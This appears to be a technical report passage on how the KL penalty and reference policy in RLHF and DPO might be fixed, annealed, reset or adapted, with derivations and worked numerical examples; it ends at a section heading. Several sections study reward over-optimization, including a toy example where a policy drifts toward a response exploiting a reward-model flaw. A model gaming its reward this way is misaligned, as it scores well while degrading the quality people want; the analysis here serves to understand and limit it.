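# Should the anchor to a reference policy weaken during preference training?

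## The reference policy, the KL penalty and the ways to vary them

In preference training, developers take a language model that has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus and adjust it toward the responses that people prefer. Most versions of this training include a penalty that grows as the model moves away from an earlier, frozen copy of itself. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers can keep β constant for the whole run, change it along the way, or replace the frozen copy with a newer one, and it is not obvious which works best.

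The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it in three steps. Developers first fine-tune the pretrained model on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). They then show annotators pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which one each annotator prefers, and fit a second network, the reward model, to those choices. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable.

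The reward model usually uses the Bradley–Terry model of choice. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that an annotator prefers y_w to y_l is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ is the logistic function. A gap of 0 between the scores gives a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. The score is a proxy reward, which stands in for the quality people care about (the gold reward) and can be wrong.

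### The objective and its optimum

For any prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over responses. Reinforcement learning calls such a distribution a policy, π. The frozen copy is the reference policy, π_ref, or the anchor, and it is usually the supervised fine-tuned model from which training starts. RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over those same responses, measured in nats. It is zero when the two distributions agree. It grows quickly when the policy puts probability on responses that the reference almost never produces, and it charges comparatively little for abandoning responses that the reference would have given.

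This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in a few lines. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximization into minimizing the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Now define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Substituting π* makes the quantity to minimize equal to KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are identical. So the optimum is π* itself: the reference policy, with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled.

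Suppose the reference gives response A a probability of 0.9 and response B a probability of 0.1, and B's reward is higher by 1. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives B a probability of 0.23, with a KL divergence from the reference of about 0.07 nats. At β = 0.1, it gives B a probability above 0.999, with a KL of about 2.3 nats. A response with zero probability under the reference also has zero probability under the optimal policy for every β.

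### Three reasons for the penalty

One reason for the penalty is that the reward model was trained on comparisons between responses of a certain kind and may be badly wrong about others. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wanted the penalty to keep the policy within the range where the reward is valid, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives the same rationale. On this account, the distance that matters is from the reward model's training data. If developers keep collecting comparisons on the current policy's responses and retraining the reward model, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some of their runs, the valid range moves, and an anchor left at the starting point becomes tighter than it needs to be. The rationale is also much weaker when a program checks the answer, as in reinforcement learning on mathematics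 or code. And the penalty never corrects the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort hedge", since the policy still optimizes the same faulty proxy, only within a smaller region. How much the penalty reduces reward over-optimization, where the proxy rises and the gold reward falls, is an empirical question taken up later.

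The penalty is also meant to preserve what the base model could already do. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues asked annotators to judge only the style of continuations to passages from books, and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. This purpose ties the anchor to the original model, and it does not fade as training goes on. The best evidence for it comes from work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, which Lambert reviews in *Regularization*. They found that the loss of earlier abilities tracked the KL divergence between the initial and the trained model very closely (R² = 0.96), even though they measured the divergence on prompts from the new task. This is a correlation, and it uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the usual penalty, so it does not establish that a larger β would have prevented the forgetting. *Training language models to follow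 instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, combined a KL penalty with continued training on pretraining text to repair losses on public language benchmarks. Presumably the penalty alone had not been enough at the strength the developers chose.

The KL penalty can also stabilize the optimization. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes the KL term as an entropy bonus, which encourages exploration and discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained two models in an asynchronous set-up, where the responses in each batch come from a policy several updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty, but a penalty of only β = 0.005 stabilized it, provided they implemented the penalty in one of two suitable ways. This argument doesn't require the reference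 policy to be the initial model, and a recent healthy checkpoint might work just as well.

A KL penalty might also fail to keep training both stable and improving. *ARMOR* (2026) found this when it resumed training from the best policy of a run that later degraded, using the usual KL penalty at various strengths to pull toward that policy. At β = 1.0, the penalty suppressed every departure from it. Lambert's *Lecture 10* reports a similar trade-off in a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. A small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe used none.

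A single run can satisfy one of these reasons but not another. For example, a developer who replaces the reference with a fresh copy of the policy every few hundred steps may keep the added stability but lose the protection for the base model's abilities.

### The options

Six arrangements come up in the experiments and proofs that follow.

| Arrangement | β during training | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|
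| Fixed penalty | constant | initial model |
| Adaptive penalty | rises or falls in response to a measured quantity, usually KL | initial model |
| Annealed penalty | falls on a schedule set in advance | initial model |
| Rising penalty | increases as training goes on | initial model |
| Reference resets | constant | a recent copy of the policy, renewed from time to time |
| No penalty | zero | none |

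The first RLHF work on language models used both a fixed β and an adaptive one. Ziegler and colleagues fixed β at 0.1 for summaries of news articles and at 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. For the style tasks, they used a controller that adjusted β to reach a chosen KL divergence from the reference, 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description. According to Lambert, practitioners have since returned to a small constant β, or to no penalty at all in many recipes for reasoning models and agents.

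Annealing the KL penalty and resetting the reference policy both weaken the anchor to the initial model. Annealing lowers the penalty per nat of divergence, but the divergence is still measured from the initial model. Resetting makes the current policy the new reference, which returns the measured divergence to zero and leaves the penalty per nat unchanged. After several resets, the policy can be far from the initial model while the penalty is almost zero.

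The closed form implies that if the reference and reward stay the same and training reaches the exact optimum, a run that anneals β down to 0.05 ends at the same policy as a run that holds β at 0.05 throughout. Any benefit from the schedule must therefore come from the path training takes, which affects the final policy only because real training stops short of the optimum. Even on a toy sentiment task with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues found that after two million training samples their policies earned significantly less than the best achievable reward at the same KL, though longer training largely closed the gap.

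### The anchor and the limit on each update

Most RLHF systems contain another restraint, which is easy to confuse with the anchor. It comes from proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced for robotics and games. PPO samples a batch of actions, which are tokens for a language model, from the current policy and then takes several gradient steps on that batch. As the policy changes, the batch becomes less representative of what the policy would now do. PPO therefore divides each action's new probability by its probability under the policy that produced the batch, and removes the incentive to push this ratio outside a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. The updated policy then produces the next batch and becomes the new point of comparison.

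PPO limits how far the policy moves in one update, but not how far it moves over a whole run. In an example from Schulman and colleagues, the first update on a simulated robot moved the policy by a KL of about 0.02. Over full training runs, the sentiment policies of Ziegler and colleagues moved a KL of 10 nats from where they began.

The PPO paper adds to the confusion by also testing a KL penalty with a coefficient called β, but that penalty measures distance from the policy before the current update. Its adaptive version doubles β when the KL exceeds 1.5 times a target and halves β when the KL falls below the target divided by 1.5. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the best clipped version scored 0.82, the best adaptive penalty 0.74 and the best fixed penalty 0.72. Without clipping or a penalty, the score was −0.39. These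 results compare ways to limit the size of each update, so they aren't evidence for or against keeping a language model near its initial state.

Resetting the reference after every update would turn the anchor into a limit on each step, and never resetting it gives the ordinary anchor, so occasional resets fall between the two. A recipe without a reference penalty can still restrain the policy in other ways. For agents that act over many turns, Lambert identifies drift from the policy that generated the samples as the failure that now matters most, and recent recipes restrict that drift while dropping the penalty for distance from the initial model.

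### Direct preference optimization

The closed form also opens a way to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The sum in Z(x) is far too large to compute. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there the Z(x) terms cancel. Rafailov and colleagues put the policy being trained in place of π* and fit it directly to the annotators' choices. The resulting method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes the average over preference pairs of

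−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

The DPO loss has no KL term, and training does not require new responses from the model. The reference policy is the baseline for each response's log-ratio, and β scales the margin between the log-ratios. To reach a scaled margin of 2, the preferred response's log-ratio must exceed the rejected one's by 20 nats at β = 0.1 but by only 4 nats at β = 0.5. A smaller β thus corresponds to a larger departure from the reference, as in RLHF, although its effect during an actual DPO run is less simple.

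### Why equal values of β need not mean equal anchors

Only the ratio r/β appears in the closed form, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. How strongly a given β constrains the policy therefore depends on the scale of the rewards. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to have a variance of 1 on the initial model's responses, while a program that checks mathematics answers typically awards 0 or 1. Some papers also write the objective differently. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) multiplies the reward by 1 − β and the KL divergence by β, so a β of 0.5 in that paper corresponds to 1 in the usual notation, and 0.9 corresponds to 9.

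Programs can't sum over every possible response, so they estimate the KL from the tokens the policy samples. With δ = π_ref/π for a sampled token, the common estimators are k1 = −log δ, k2 = ½(log δ)² and k3 = δ − 1 − log δ. Both k1 and k3 average to the true KL, and k3 is often less noisy. A program can then subtract the estimate from the reward, as PPO-based RLHF usually does. In that case, the reward model's score arrives at the end of the response, while the penalty is spread across its tokens (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The program can instead add the estimate to the training loss and differentiate through it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO popular for reasoning models, does this with k3.

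An accurate estimate of the KL does not guarantee an accurate gradient. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the methods by the coefficient each one uses to push down the log-probability of a sampled response. For k1 in the reward, the coefficient is log(π/π_ref), which gives the correct gradient, and k2 in the loss matches it when the samples come from the current policy. For k3 in the loss, the coefficient is 1 − π_ref/π, which can never exceed 1. If training has made a response 20 times as probable as it was under the reference, the correct coefficient is about 3.0, but k3 in the loss gives 0.95. For a response that has become 20 times less probable, k3 gives −19 instead of about −3.0. GRPO's usual penalty, which is k3 in the loss, is therefore too weak where the policy has greatly raised probabilities and too strong where it has greatly lowered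 them. With k1 in the loss, the expected gradient is zero, so no value of β anchors the policy.

Shah and colleagues measured the effects of such choices by training Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on competition mathematics with β fixed at 0.05. With k1 in the reward, the model scored 64.0% on a standard test set and 64.7% on college biology questions outside its training. With k3 in the loss, it scored 61.3% and 52.5%. When they moved k3 into the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β they tried.

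Runs that use the same program and the same β can still end at different distances from the reference policy. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs differing only in their random seed sometimes reached quite different KL values, so they built a controller.

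## What continuation and proximal-point theory predict

Lowering β on a schedule is a continuation method, and resetting the reference policy is a proximal-point method. Both have theorems for learners that solve each optimization problem exactly. If the reward stays the same, such a learner passes through the same policies under either method, so one method can give better results than the other only because real training is inexact.

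### Following the optimum as β falls

A continuation method, also called a homotopy method, solves a hard optimization problem by starting with an easy one and making it gradually harder until it becomes the original problem. At each step, the solver starts its search from the previous solution. In *Continuation Path Learning for Homotopy Optimization*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2023) cite Blake and Zisserman (1987) as an early source and warn that results can depend heavily on the schedule for moving from the easy problem to the hard one, and that there is no clear principle for designing that schedule.

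The series is often one problem with a shrinking penalty. Parodi, Benvenuto and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Implicit Inverse Problems with Homotopy-Based Regularization Path*, try to recover the equations that govern a system from noisy measurements, with a penalty that favors equations with few terms. They start with a penalty weight large enough to make the solution unique, then lower it in 100 steps from 1 to 0.000001. They begin each search from the previous answer and stop it before it converges.

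Preference training fits this template well, because the easy problem needs no solving. As β goes to infinity, the optimal policy is the reference policy, which is where training starts anyway. As β falls, the closed-form optimum given earlier traces a path:

π_β(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(m r(x, y)), with m = 1/β

The multiplier m starts at zero and rises as β falls. The path has no gaps or branches, because each probability is a smooth function of m. In other applications, one must prove separately that such a path exists.

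The penalized objective is also strictly concave over distributions whenever β is above zero, so it has a single optimum, and only the final β matters to an exact solver. Expected reward is the sum of π(y)r(y) over responses, which is linear in the probabilities. The term −β KL(π ‖ π_ref) adds a negative second derivative, −β/π(y), for each response.

This removes the usual reason for continuation, which is to avoid bad local optima. A schedule can still matter if the optimization is inexact, if training stops before reaching the optimum, or if the objective is not concave in the parameters being trained.

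Those quantities are the network's weights. Suppose a prompt has only two responses, with rewards 0 and 1, and a single weight w gives the better one a probability of p = σ(w). The expected reward is then σ(w), which curves upward wherever p is below one half. Its slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.01. Gradient ascent therefore moves very slowly when the good response is rare, even though the expected reward always increases with w.

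With one independent weight per response, the penalized objective still has a single optimum, and the only difficulty is how quickly training reaches it. But in a real network, responses share weights, so raising the probability of one changes the probabilities of others. Separate local optima can then exist, and the path training takes can determine which one it reaches. Slow progress can be a serious problem even without shared weights, as Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* by proving that training can stall when the anchor is fixed (covered later).

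### What the penalty costs, and how fast to remove it

A lower β permits a higher reward, and a short argument limits how much reward the penalty can cost. Let J(π) be the expected reward of a policy, and let π* be a policy that reaches the highest possible value, J*. Since π_β maximizes the penalized objective, it scores at least as well on it as π* does:

J(π_β) − β KL(π_β ‖ π_ref) ≥ J* − β KL(π* ‖ π_ref)

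The KL divergence on the left is never negative, so dropping it and rearranging gives

J* − J(π_β) ≤ β KL(π* ‖ π_ref)

The gap on the left is the regularization bias, and it shrinks at least in proportion to β. If one response is best and the reference produces it once in 1,000 samples, the KL divergence on the right is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. At β = 0.1, the penalty then lowers the reward by at most 0.69 units. This bound is informative if rewards range from 0 to 10, but barely so if they range from 0 to 1.

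The bound also depends on having a good reference. For a uniform reference over N responses, the KL divergence is log N. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 500-token responses, log N is about 5,800. Pretraining reduces the divergence to single or double digits for prompts that the model can already sometimes answer well.

*Entropy Annealing for Policy Mirror Descent in Continuous Time and Space* (Sethi, Šiška and Zhang, 2024) works out how quickly to lower a penalty of this kind. A controller steers a randomly moving state until the state leaves some region. The controller minimizes a cost accumulated along the way plus τ times the KL divergence from a fixed reference distribution, so τ plays the role of β. The algorithm follows exact gradients in continuous time, with no neural network and no sampling noise.

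They split the remaining error into the regularization bias and the optimization error, which is the distance from the optimum of the current penalized problem. A larger τ increases the bias but speeds up the optimization. With constant τ, the optimization error after running time s is at most a KL divergence multiplied by τ/(e^{τs} − 1). At s = 10, this factor is about 0.00005 for τ = 1 and 0.058 for τ = 0.1, and it approaches 0.1 as τ goes to zero. The best schedule lowers τ to reduce the bias, but slowly enough for the optimization to keep up.

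| Actions | Penalty weight τ | Bound on the total error |
|---|---|---|
| Finite set | constant at 1/S, for a run of known length S | proportional to 1/S |
| Finite set | 1/(1 + s), falling with time s | proportional to 1/s |
| General set, with an extra assumption | constant at log(S + 1)/S | 1/S, up to logarithmic factors |
| General set, with an extra assumption | 1/√(1 + s), falling with time s | 1/√s, up to a logarithmic factor |

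For a finite set of actions, annealing doesn't improve the rate. Its only benefit is that the developer doesn't have to choose the run length in advance. For general sets, annealing has a worse guarantee than a well-chosen constant penalty. Lowering the penalty too fast also weakens the guarantee. With τ = log(1 + s)/(1 + s), the bound shrinks only as 1/log s. These are all upper bounds, so a weaker one doesn't prove that the algorithm is slower. Sethi and colleagues leave open whether another schedule would do better.

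Their main argument for having a penalty at all concerns continuous actions, such as a steering angle. The optimal policy there usually concentrates on a single point, so its KL divergence from a spread-out starting policy is infinite and the bound for training without a penalty becomes useless. With a length limit, language models choose from a finite set of responses, so this argument doesn't carry over.

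The one-response version of their algorithm is simple enough to solve by hand. Whatever the schedule, the policy stays on the path π_ref exp(m r), and only the multiplier changes:

dm/ds = 1 − β(s) m, starting from m = 0

The reward increases m at a constant rate, and the penalty reduces it in proportion to m. At s = 10, m is 10 without a penalty, 6.3 with β fixed at 0.1, and 5.5 with β annealed as 1/(1 + s). These values are the exact optima for β = 0.10, 0.16 and 0.18, respectively. The annealed run is the slowest, and stopping the unpenalized run at s = 5.5 would have produced the same policy as the annealed run.

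The KL divergence from the reference rises along the path at a rate of m times the variance of the reward, so it never decreases. This gives a testable prediction that two ideal runs ending at the same KL divergence will have the same policy and the same gold reward, whatever their schedules. If annealing gives a higher gold reward at equal KL in an experiment, the cause is imperfect optimization or something else that this model leaves out. Real training does leave the path, because ordinary gradient ascent scales the update for each response by its current probability and so neglects rare responses, while the idealized algorithm does not.

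### Resetting the reference as a proximal-point method

Bernard Martinet introduced the proximal-point method in 1970, and R. Tyrrell Rockafellar developed its general theory in 1976. To maximize a function f, the method repeatedly solves

x_{k+1} = the x that maximizes f(x) − ‖x − x_k‖²/(2c)

where c is a positive constant. The quadratic penalty keeps each solution close to the last one and makes the problem better behaved. It also moves along with the solution. If f is concave, the sequence can come to rest only at a maximum of f, because the penalty has zero slope at the current point and so cannot hold back an improvement there. A penalty with a fixed center, in contrast, leaves a permanent bias.

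For policies, the KL divergence takes the place of squared distance:

π_{k+1} = the π that maximizes E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_k)

This is preference training with the reference reset after every solution. *Policy Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, 2021) studies an update of the same form for problems with many steps. Mirror descent replaces the objective with a linear approximation before adding the penalty, but the expected reward of a single response is already linear in the probabilities, so here mirror descent is the same as the proximal-point method.

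Each round multiplies every response's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Doing this twice multiplies the original probabilities by exp(2r/β), so after k rounds

π_k(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(k r(x, y)/β)

This is exactly the optimum of a single problem anchored to the original reference at strength β/k. If the strength differs from round to round, the contributions add up:

1/β_eff = 1/β_1 + 1/β_2 + … + 1/β_k

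Ten rounds at β = 0.5 end at the same policy as one round at β = 0.05. For rounds at β = 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the reciprocals sum to 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, so the effective β is 1/7, or about 0.14. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives the constant-β case for language models and tests the equivalence in a summarization experiment discussed later.

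Resets at a constant β therefore loosen the tie to the original model, and we can put a number on how much. The optimal policy must score at least as well on the penalized objective as the reference itself, whose KL term is zero, so

KL(π_β ‖ π_ref) ≤ (J(π_β) − J(π_ref))/β

With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, a policy at the optimum can't be more than 10 nats from its anchor. Five rounds with anchor resets raise that limit to 50 nats from the original model, even though the KL divergence measured within each round never exceeds 10.

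The identity also turns the bias bound into a convergence rate. After k exact rounds, the gap to the best achievable reward is at most β KL(π* ‖ π_ref)/k. Huang and colleagues state this result in terms of coverage, C, which they obtain by taking one over the reference's total probability of giving a best response and averaging that over prompts. Their bound for exact mirror descent is

J* − J(π_k) ≤ β log C / k

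It follows from the bias bound because an average of logarithms can't exceed the logarithm of the average. If C is 1,000, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 takes one problem at β = 0.007 or 139 rounds at β = 1. The single problem's optimum is very far from the starting policy, whereas each of the 139 problems has an optimum near the policy it starts from. Whether the extra rounds are worthwhile depends on how hard the single problem is to solve, which the bound doesn't address.

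Nor does the bound require perfect solutions. Huang and colleagues prove that over T rounds the final policy keeps almost the same guarantee, with log 2C in place of log C, if the KL divergence from each round's policy to that round's exact optimum is at most

1/(64 C T² log(eT))

For C = 10 and T = 10, this is about five millionths of a nat. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. Still, nothing guarantees that a typical run with a fixed number of gradient steps between resets gets close to that accuracy. The theorem shows that the ideal sequence tolerates some error, but not that language-model training stays within that tolerance.

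### Combining a fixed anchor with a moving one

Some algorithms use both penalties at once. Lan proves that with a moving penalty of constant strength, the error after k rounds falls in proportion to 1/k. He then adds a second penalty toward the initial policy and multiplies its weight each round by γ, the problem's discount factor for future costs. The error then falls much faster, roughly as kγ^k. In another version, he halves the weight after each block of rounds, which removes the factor of k. Both results assume a uniform initial policy.

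The same scheme also weakens the moving penalty at the same rate as the anchor, so it supports an annealed anchor less strongly than it first appears. *On the Convergence of Policy in Unregularized Policy Mirror Descent* (Lin and Zhang, 2022) restates a theorem by Lin Xiao for a method with no fixed anchor. The error is again proportional to 1/k when the moving penalty has constant strength, and it shrinks geometrically when the penalty does. The speed therefore does not depend on the decaying tie to the initial policy. It follows from the addition rule, because if β halves in each round, each round adds twice as much to m as the one before.

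A fixed anchor that does not decay has a different effect. Suppose that each round subtracts β KL(π ‖ π_ref) for the original model and λ KL(π ‖ π_k) for the latest policy. The exact solution stays on the same path, and its multiplier follows

m_{k+1} = (λ m_k + 1)/(β + λ)

This settles at m = 1/β for any value of λ. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.9, the multiplier rises from 1 to 1.9 to 2.7 and eventually approaches 10. The fixed penalty sets this limit, and the moving penalty controls how quickly the policy approaches it. This suggests that developers who want the stability of a recent reference could, as a compromise, also keep a weak penalty toward the original model.

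Resets are no longer equivalent to a lower β if the reward changes. Suppose that developers retrain the reward model between rounds, using comparisons of the current policy's responses. After two rounds with a reset in between, the policy is proportional to π_ref exp(r_1/β + r_2/β). The first reward model's mistakes remain in the exponent, and the second model has to outweigh them. With the original anchor, the exact optimum depends on r_2 but not on r_1. Resets and annealing therefore lead to different policies even with perfect optimization, and the fixed anchor has the advantage that a bad reward stops affecting the optimum once it is replaced.

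When an agent takes many steps, the value of an action depends on what the policy will do afterward, so it changes as the policy improves. Lin and Zhang derive a cumulative update that sums the action values from each round, weighted by that round's step size. The step sizes still accumulate, but they no longer multiply one fixed reward, so k rounds at β need not match a single problem at β/k.

### When the proxy reward is wrong

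All of these bounds concern the reward that training maximizes, and moving closer to its maximum helps only if that reward is right. Parodi and colleagues also report semi-convergence, a version of this problem known from work on noisy measurements. As the penalty weight falls, the estimate first approaches the truth, then moves away from it as it starts to fit the noise.

For preference training, the path formula gives the exact turning point. A small increase in m changes the log-probability of each response by an amount proportional to r(y) − E[r], so responses with above-average proxy reward gain probability and the rest lose it. Sethi and colleagues use the general form of this derivative. If g is the gold reward, it follows that

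d E[g]/dm = E[g (r − E[r])] = Cov(r, g)

where the averages are over responses from π_β. Replacing g with r gives the variance of the proxy, so the proxy reward can never fall as β falls. The gold reward rises only while its covariance with the proxy is positive.

The relevant covariance is the one within each prompt, averaged over prompts. If a reward model gives high scores to answers on easy prompts and low scores to answers on hard ones, its scores may correlate well with quality overall, but this doesn't help training, because training changes the policy's answers, not the prompts. The covariance must also be positive under the current policy. A test on the reference policy's responses shows only whether the first small step is in the right direction.

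To illustrate the reversal, suppose that a prompt has three possible responses: A is a plain answer, B is a better one, and C exploits a flaw in the reward model. The reference gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and their gold rewards are 0, 1 and −1.

| β | Probabilities of A, B and C | KL from the reference (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Cov(r, g) |
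|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (reference) | 0.900, 0.090, 0.010 | 0 | 0.110 | 0.080 | +0.061 |
| 1 | 0.739, 0.201, 0.061 | 0.12 | 0.322 | 0.140 | +0.034 |
| 0.75 | 0.650, 0.246, 0.104 | 0.28 | 0.454 | 0.143 | −0.026 |
| 0.5 | 0.426, 0.315, 0.259 | 0.92 | 0.832 | 0.056 | −0.249 |
| 0.25 | 0.025, 0.138, 0.837 | 3.67 | 1.812 | −0.699 | −0.270 |

The covariance reaches zero at β = 0.82, where the gold reward peaks at 0.144. Below about β = 0.53, the trained policy is worse than the reference it started from. The proxy reward keeps rising as β falls.

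The reward model looks accurate at the start because the reference rarely produces C. If we draw two responses from the reference and they differ, the reward model ranks them correctly 89% of the time, since nearly all such pairs consist of A and B. If we draw them from the policy at β = 0.5 instead, the figure is 41%. The reward model hasn't changed, but the policy produces many more of the pairs that the reward model ranks incorrectly.

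In the same example, resetting the reference between rounds has the same effect as lowering β. One round at β = 1 gives the probabilities in the second row, 0.739, 0.201 and 0.061. If that policy becomes the new reference, a second round at β = 1 multiplies these probabilities by 1, 2.718 and 7.389, giving 0.739, 0.546 and 0.448. Dividing by their sum, 1.732, gives 0.426, 0.315 and 0.259, which is the row for β = 0.5. The gold reward has fallen from 0.140 to 0.056, although β was 1 throughout. The KL divergence from each round's reference was 0.12 nats in the first round and 0.28 in the second, but the policy is now 0.92 nats from the original model. Two more such rounds would give the row for β = 0.25.

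The bias bound also holds in this example, but it guarantees little about quality. The best proxy reward is 2, and the policy that always gives C has a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats, from the reference. At β = 0.25, the bound therefore allows a proxy shortfall of up to 1.15. The actual shortfall is only 0.19, but the gold reward is 1.70 below its best value.

Annealing from a high β would improve the gold reward here until β reached 0.82 and reduce it afterward. A run with β fixed at 0.82 would reach the same best policy. To find that point, a developer needs some gold labels on fresh samples from the current policy, because the proxy score and the KL divergence both keep rising smoothly as the gold reward peaks and falls.

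## Adaptive penalties that steer toward a KL target

Developers often find it easier to choose how far a model should move from the reference policy than to choose β. With an adaptive penalty, the developer sets a target distance and a controller adjusts β to meet that target.

### The controller in early RLHF

Ziegler and colleagues built their controller so that they could compare runs at the same KL divergence. It computes the relative error between the measured and the target KL, and clips it:

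e_t = clip((KL(π_t ‖ π_ref) − KL_target)/KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

It then multiplies β by a factor close to one:

β_{t+1} = β_t (1 + K_β e_t), with K_β = 0.1

One update can therefore change β by at most 2%. The table shows five updates with a target of 6 nats, the value for the vivid-description task. The KL readings are invented and climb much faster than they would in a real run.

| Update | Measured KL (nats) | Relative error | Clipped error | β before | β after |
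|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.92 | −0.20 | 0.1000 | 0.0980 |
| 2 | 3.0 | −0.50 | −0.20 | 0.0980 | 0.0960 |
| 3 | 5.4 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.0960 | 0.0951 |
| 4 | 6.6 | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0.0951 | 0.0960 |
| 5 | 9.0 | +0.50 | +0.20 | 0.0960 | 0.0980 |

At the maximum rate, β takes 35 updates to double. If the controller updates β once per batch of 1,024 samples, a run of two million samples has about 1,950 updates, enough for β to change by a very large factor.

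Each change in log β is roughly proportional to the error, so log β is a running total of past errors. As a result, β settles only when the KL divergence is on target, and the controller can overshoot. Training starts at a KL of zero, and β falls by 2% per update until the KL reaches 80% of the target. If that takes 100 updates, β drops from 0.1 to 0.013. If 0.1 is the value that holds the policy at the target, the controller needs at least another 100 updates to bring β back up, and the policy can move well past the target in the meantime.

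Controlling the KL distance let Ziegler and colleagues look for other causes of differences in reward. In one test, they replaced the human annotators with a sentiment classifier and set the target to 8 nats. Policies trained with a reward model that had learned from 20,000 to 60,000 simulated comparisons achieved nearly as much true reward as policies trained directly on the classifier's score.

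### The adaptive penalty in PPO

The adaptive penalty in the 2017 PPO paper limits the size of each update, not the policy's distance from the initial model. Schulman and colleagues tried targets of 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 nats per update. If every update moves the policy by 0.01 nats, a controller with that target does not change β, whether the policy is 1 nat or 50 nats from the initial model.

Their controller also adjusts β much faster, doubling or halving it in one step, so the starting value hardly matters. They wanted an adaptive rule because a single β rarely works well across different problems, or even throughout one problem, as conditions change while the policy learns. This difficulty was only mild in their own results, where fixed values of β from 0.3 to 10 all scored between 0.62 and 0.72 on the robotics tasks.

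*Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) still uses this rule, with a target of 0.02 nats per update and β kept between 0.01 and 5.

### β as the price of a KL budget

A KL target turns the penalized problem into the constrained problem of maximizing expected reward subject to KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ κ, where κ is the target in nats. The standard way to solve it is to subtract β(KL − κ) from the reward, where β is a Lagrange multiplier, and look for the β at which the policy's KL equals κ.

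The path of optimal policies from the previous section shows what β measures. As m = 1/β increases, the expected reward rises at a rate of Var(r) and the KL divergence at a rate of m Var(r), so

dE[r]/dKL = 1/m = β

At the optimum, β is the extra reward from allowing one more nat of KL divergence. If the learner is exact and the reward doesn't change, a KL target leads to the same policy as some constant β, and the controller is just a way to find that constant.

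A KL target is more robust than a constant β when the scale of the reward changes. Suppose a developer retrains the reward model and its scores all double. A fixed β of 0.75 would then have the effect that 0.375 had before. In the earlier example with three responses, the policy would move 1.9 nats from the reference instead of 0.28, and the gold reward would fall from 0.143 to −0.18. A controller with a target of 0.28 nats would settle at β = 1.5 and produce the same policy as before.

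But the target can be wrong. In the same example, the gold reward peaks at 0.22 nats, and a target of 0.92 nats produces a policy worse than the reference. Finding a good target takes the same gold labels as finding a good β. A target can also be out of reach. The policy with the highest proxy reward in the example is 4.6 nats from the reference, so a controller with a target of 6 nats would keep lowering β. Ziegler and colleagues' controller lowers β when the KL is below the target and raises it when the KL is above, whereas a true budget would let the policy stay below the target.

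With a constant KL target, β can rise during training, whereas an annealing schedule lowers it. Under the simple learning rule from the previous section, dm/ds = 1 − βm, the fastest way to reach m = 10 and stay there is to keep β at zero until m reaches 10 and then hold it at 0.1. An adaptive controller also raises β if the policy discovers a new way to score highly, because each nat of KL then yields more reward. The controller cannot distinguish a better answer from a flaw in the reward model, so it restrains both.

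To anneal with a controller, a developer would raise the KL target on a schedule. In the three-response example, halving β from 0.5 to 0.25 corresponds to quadrupling the target, from 0.92 to 3.67 nats. Scheduling the target lets the developer choose that jump in advance instead of discovering it during the run, as happens when scheduling β. This report later covers some recipes for long reasoning runs that raise β on purpose and some versions of DPO that adjust it by feedback.

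### Putting limits on the rewards instead

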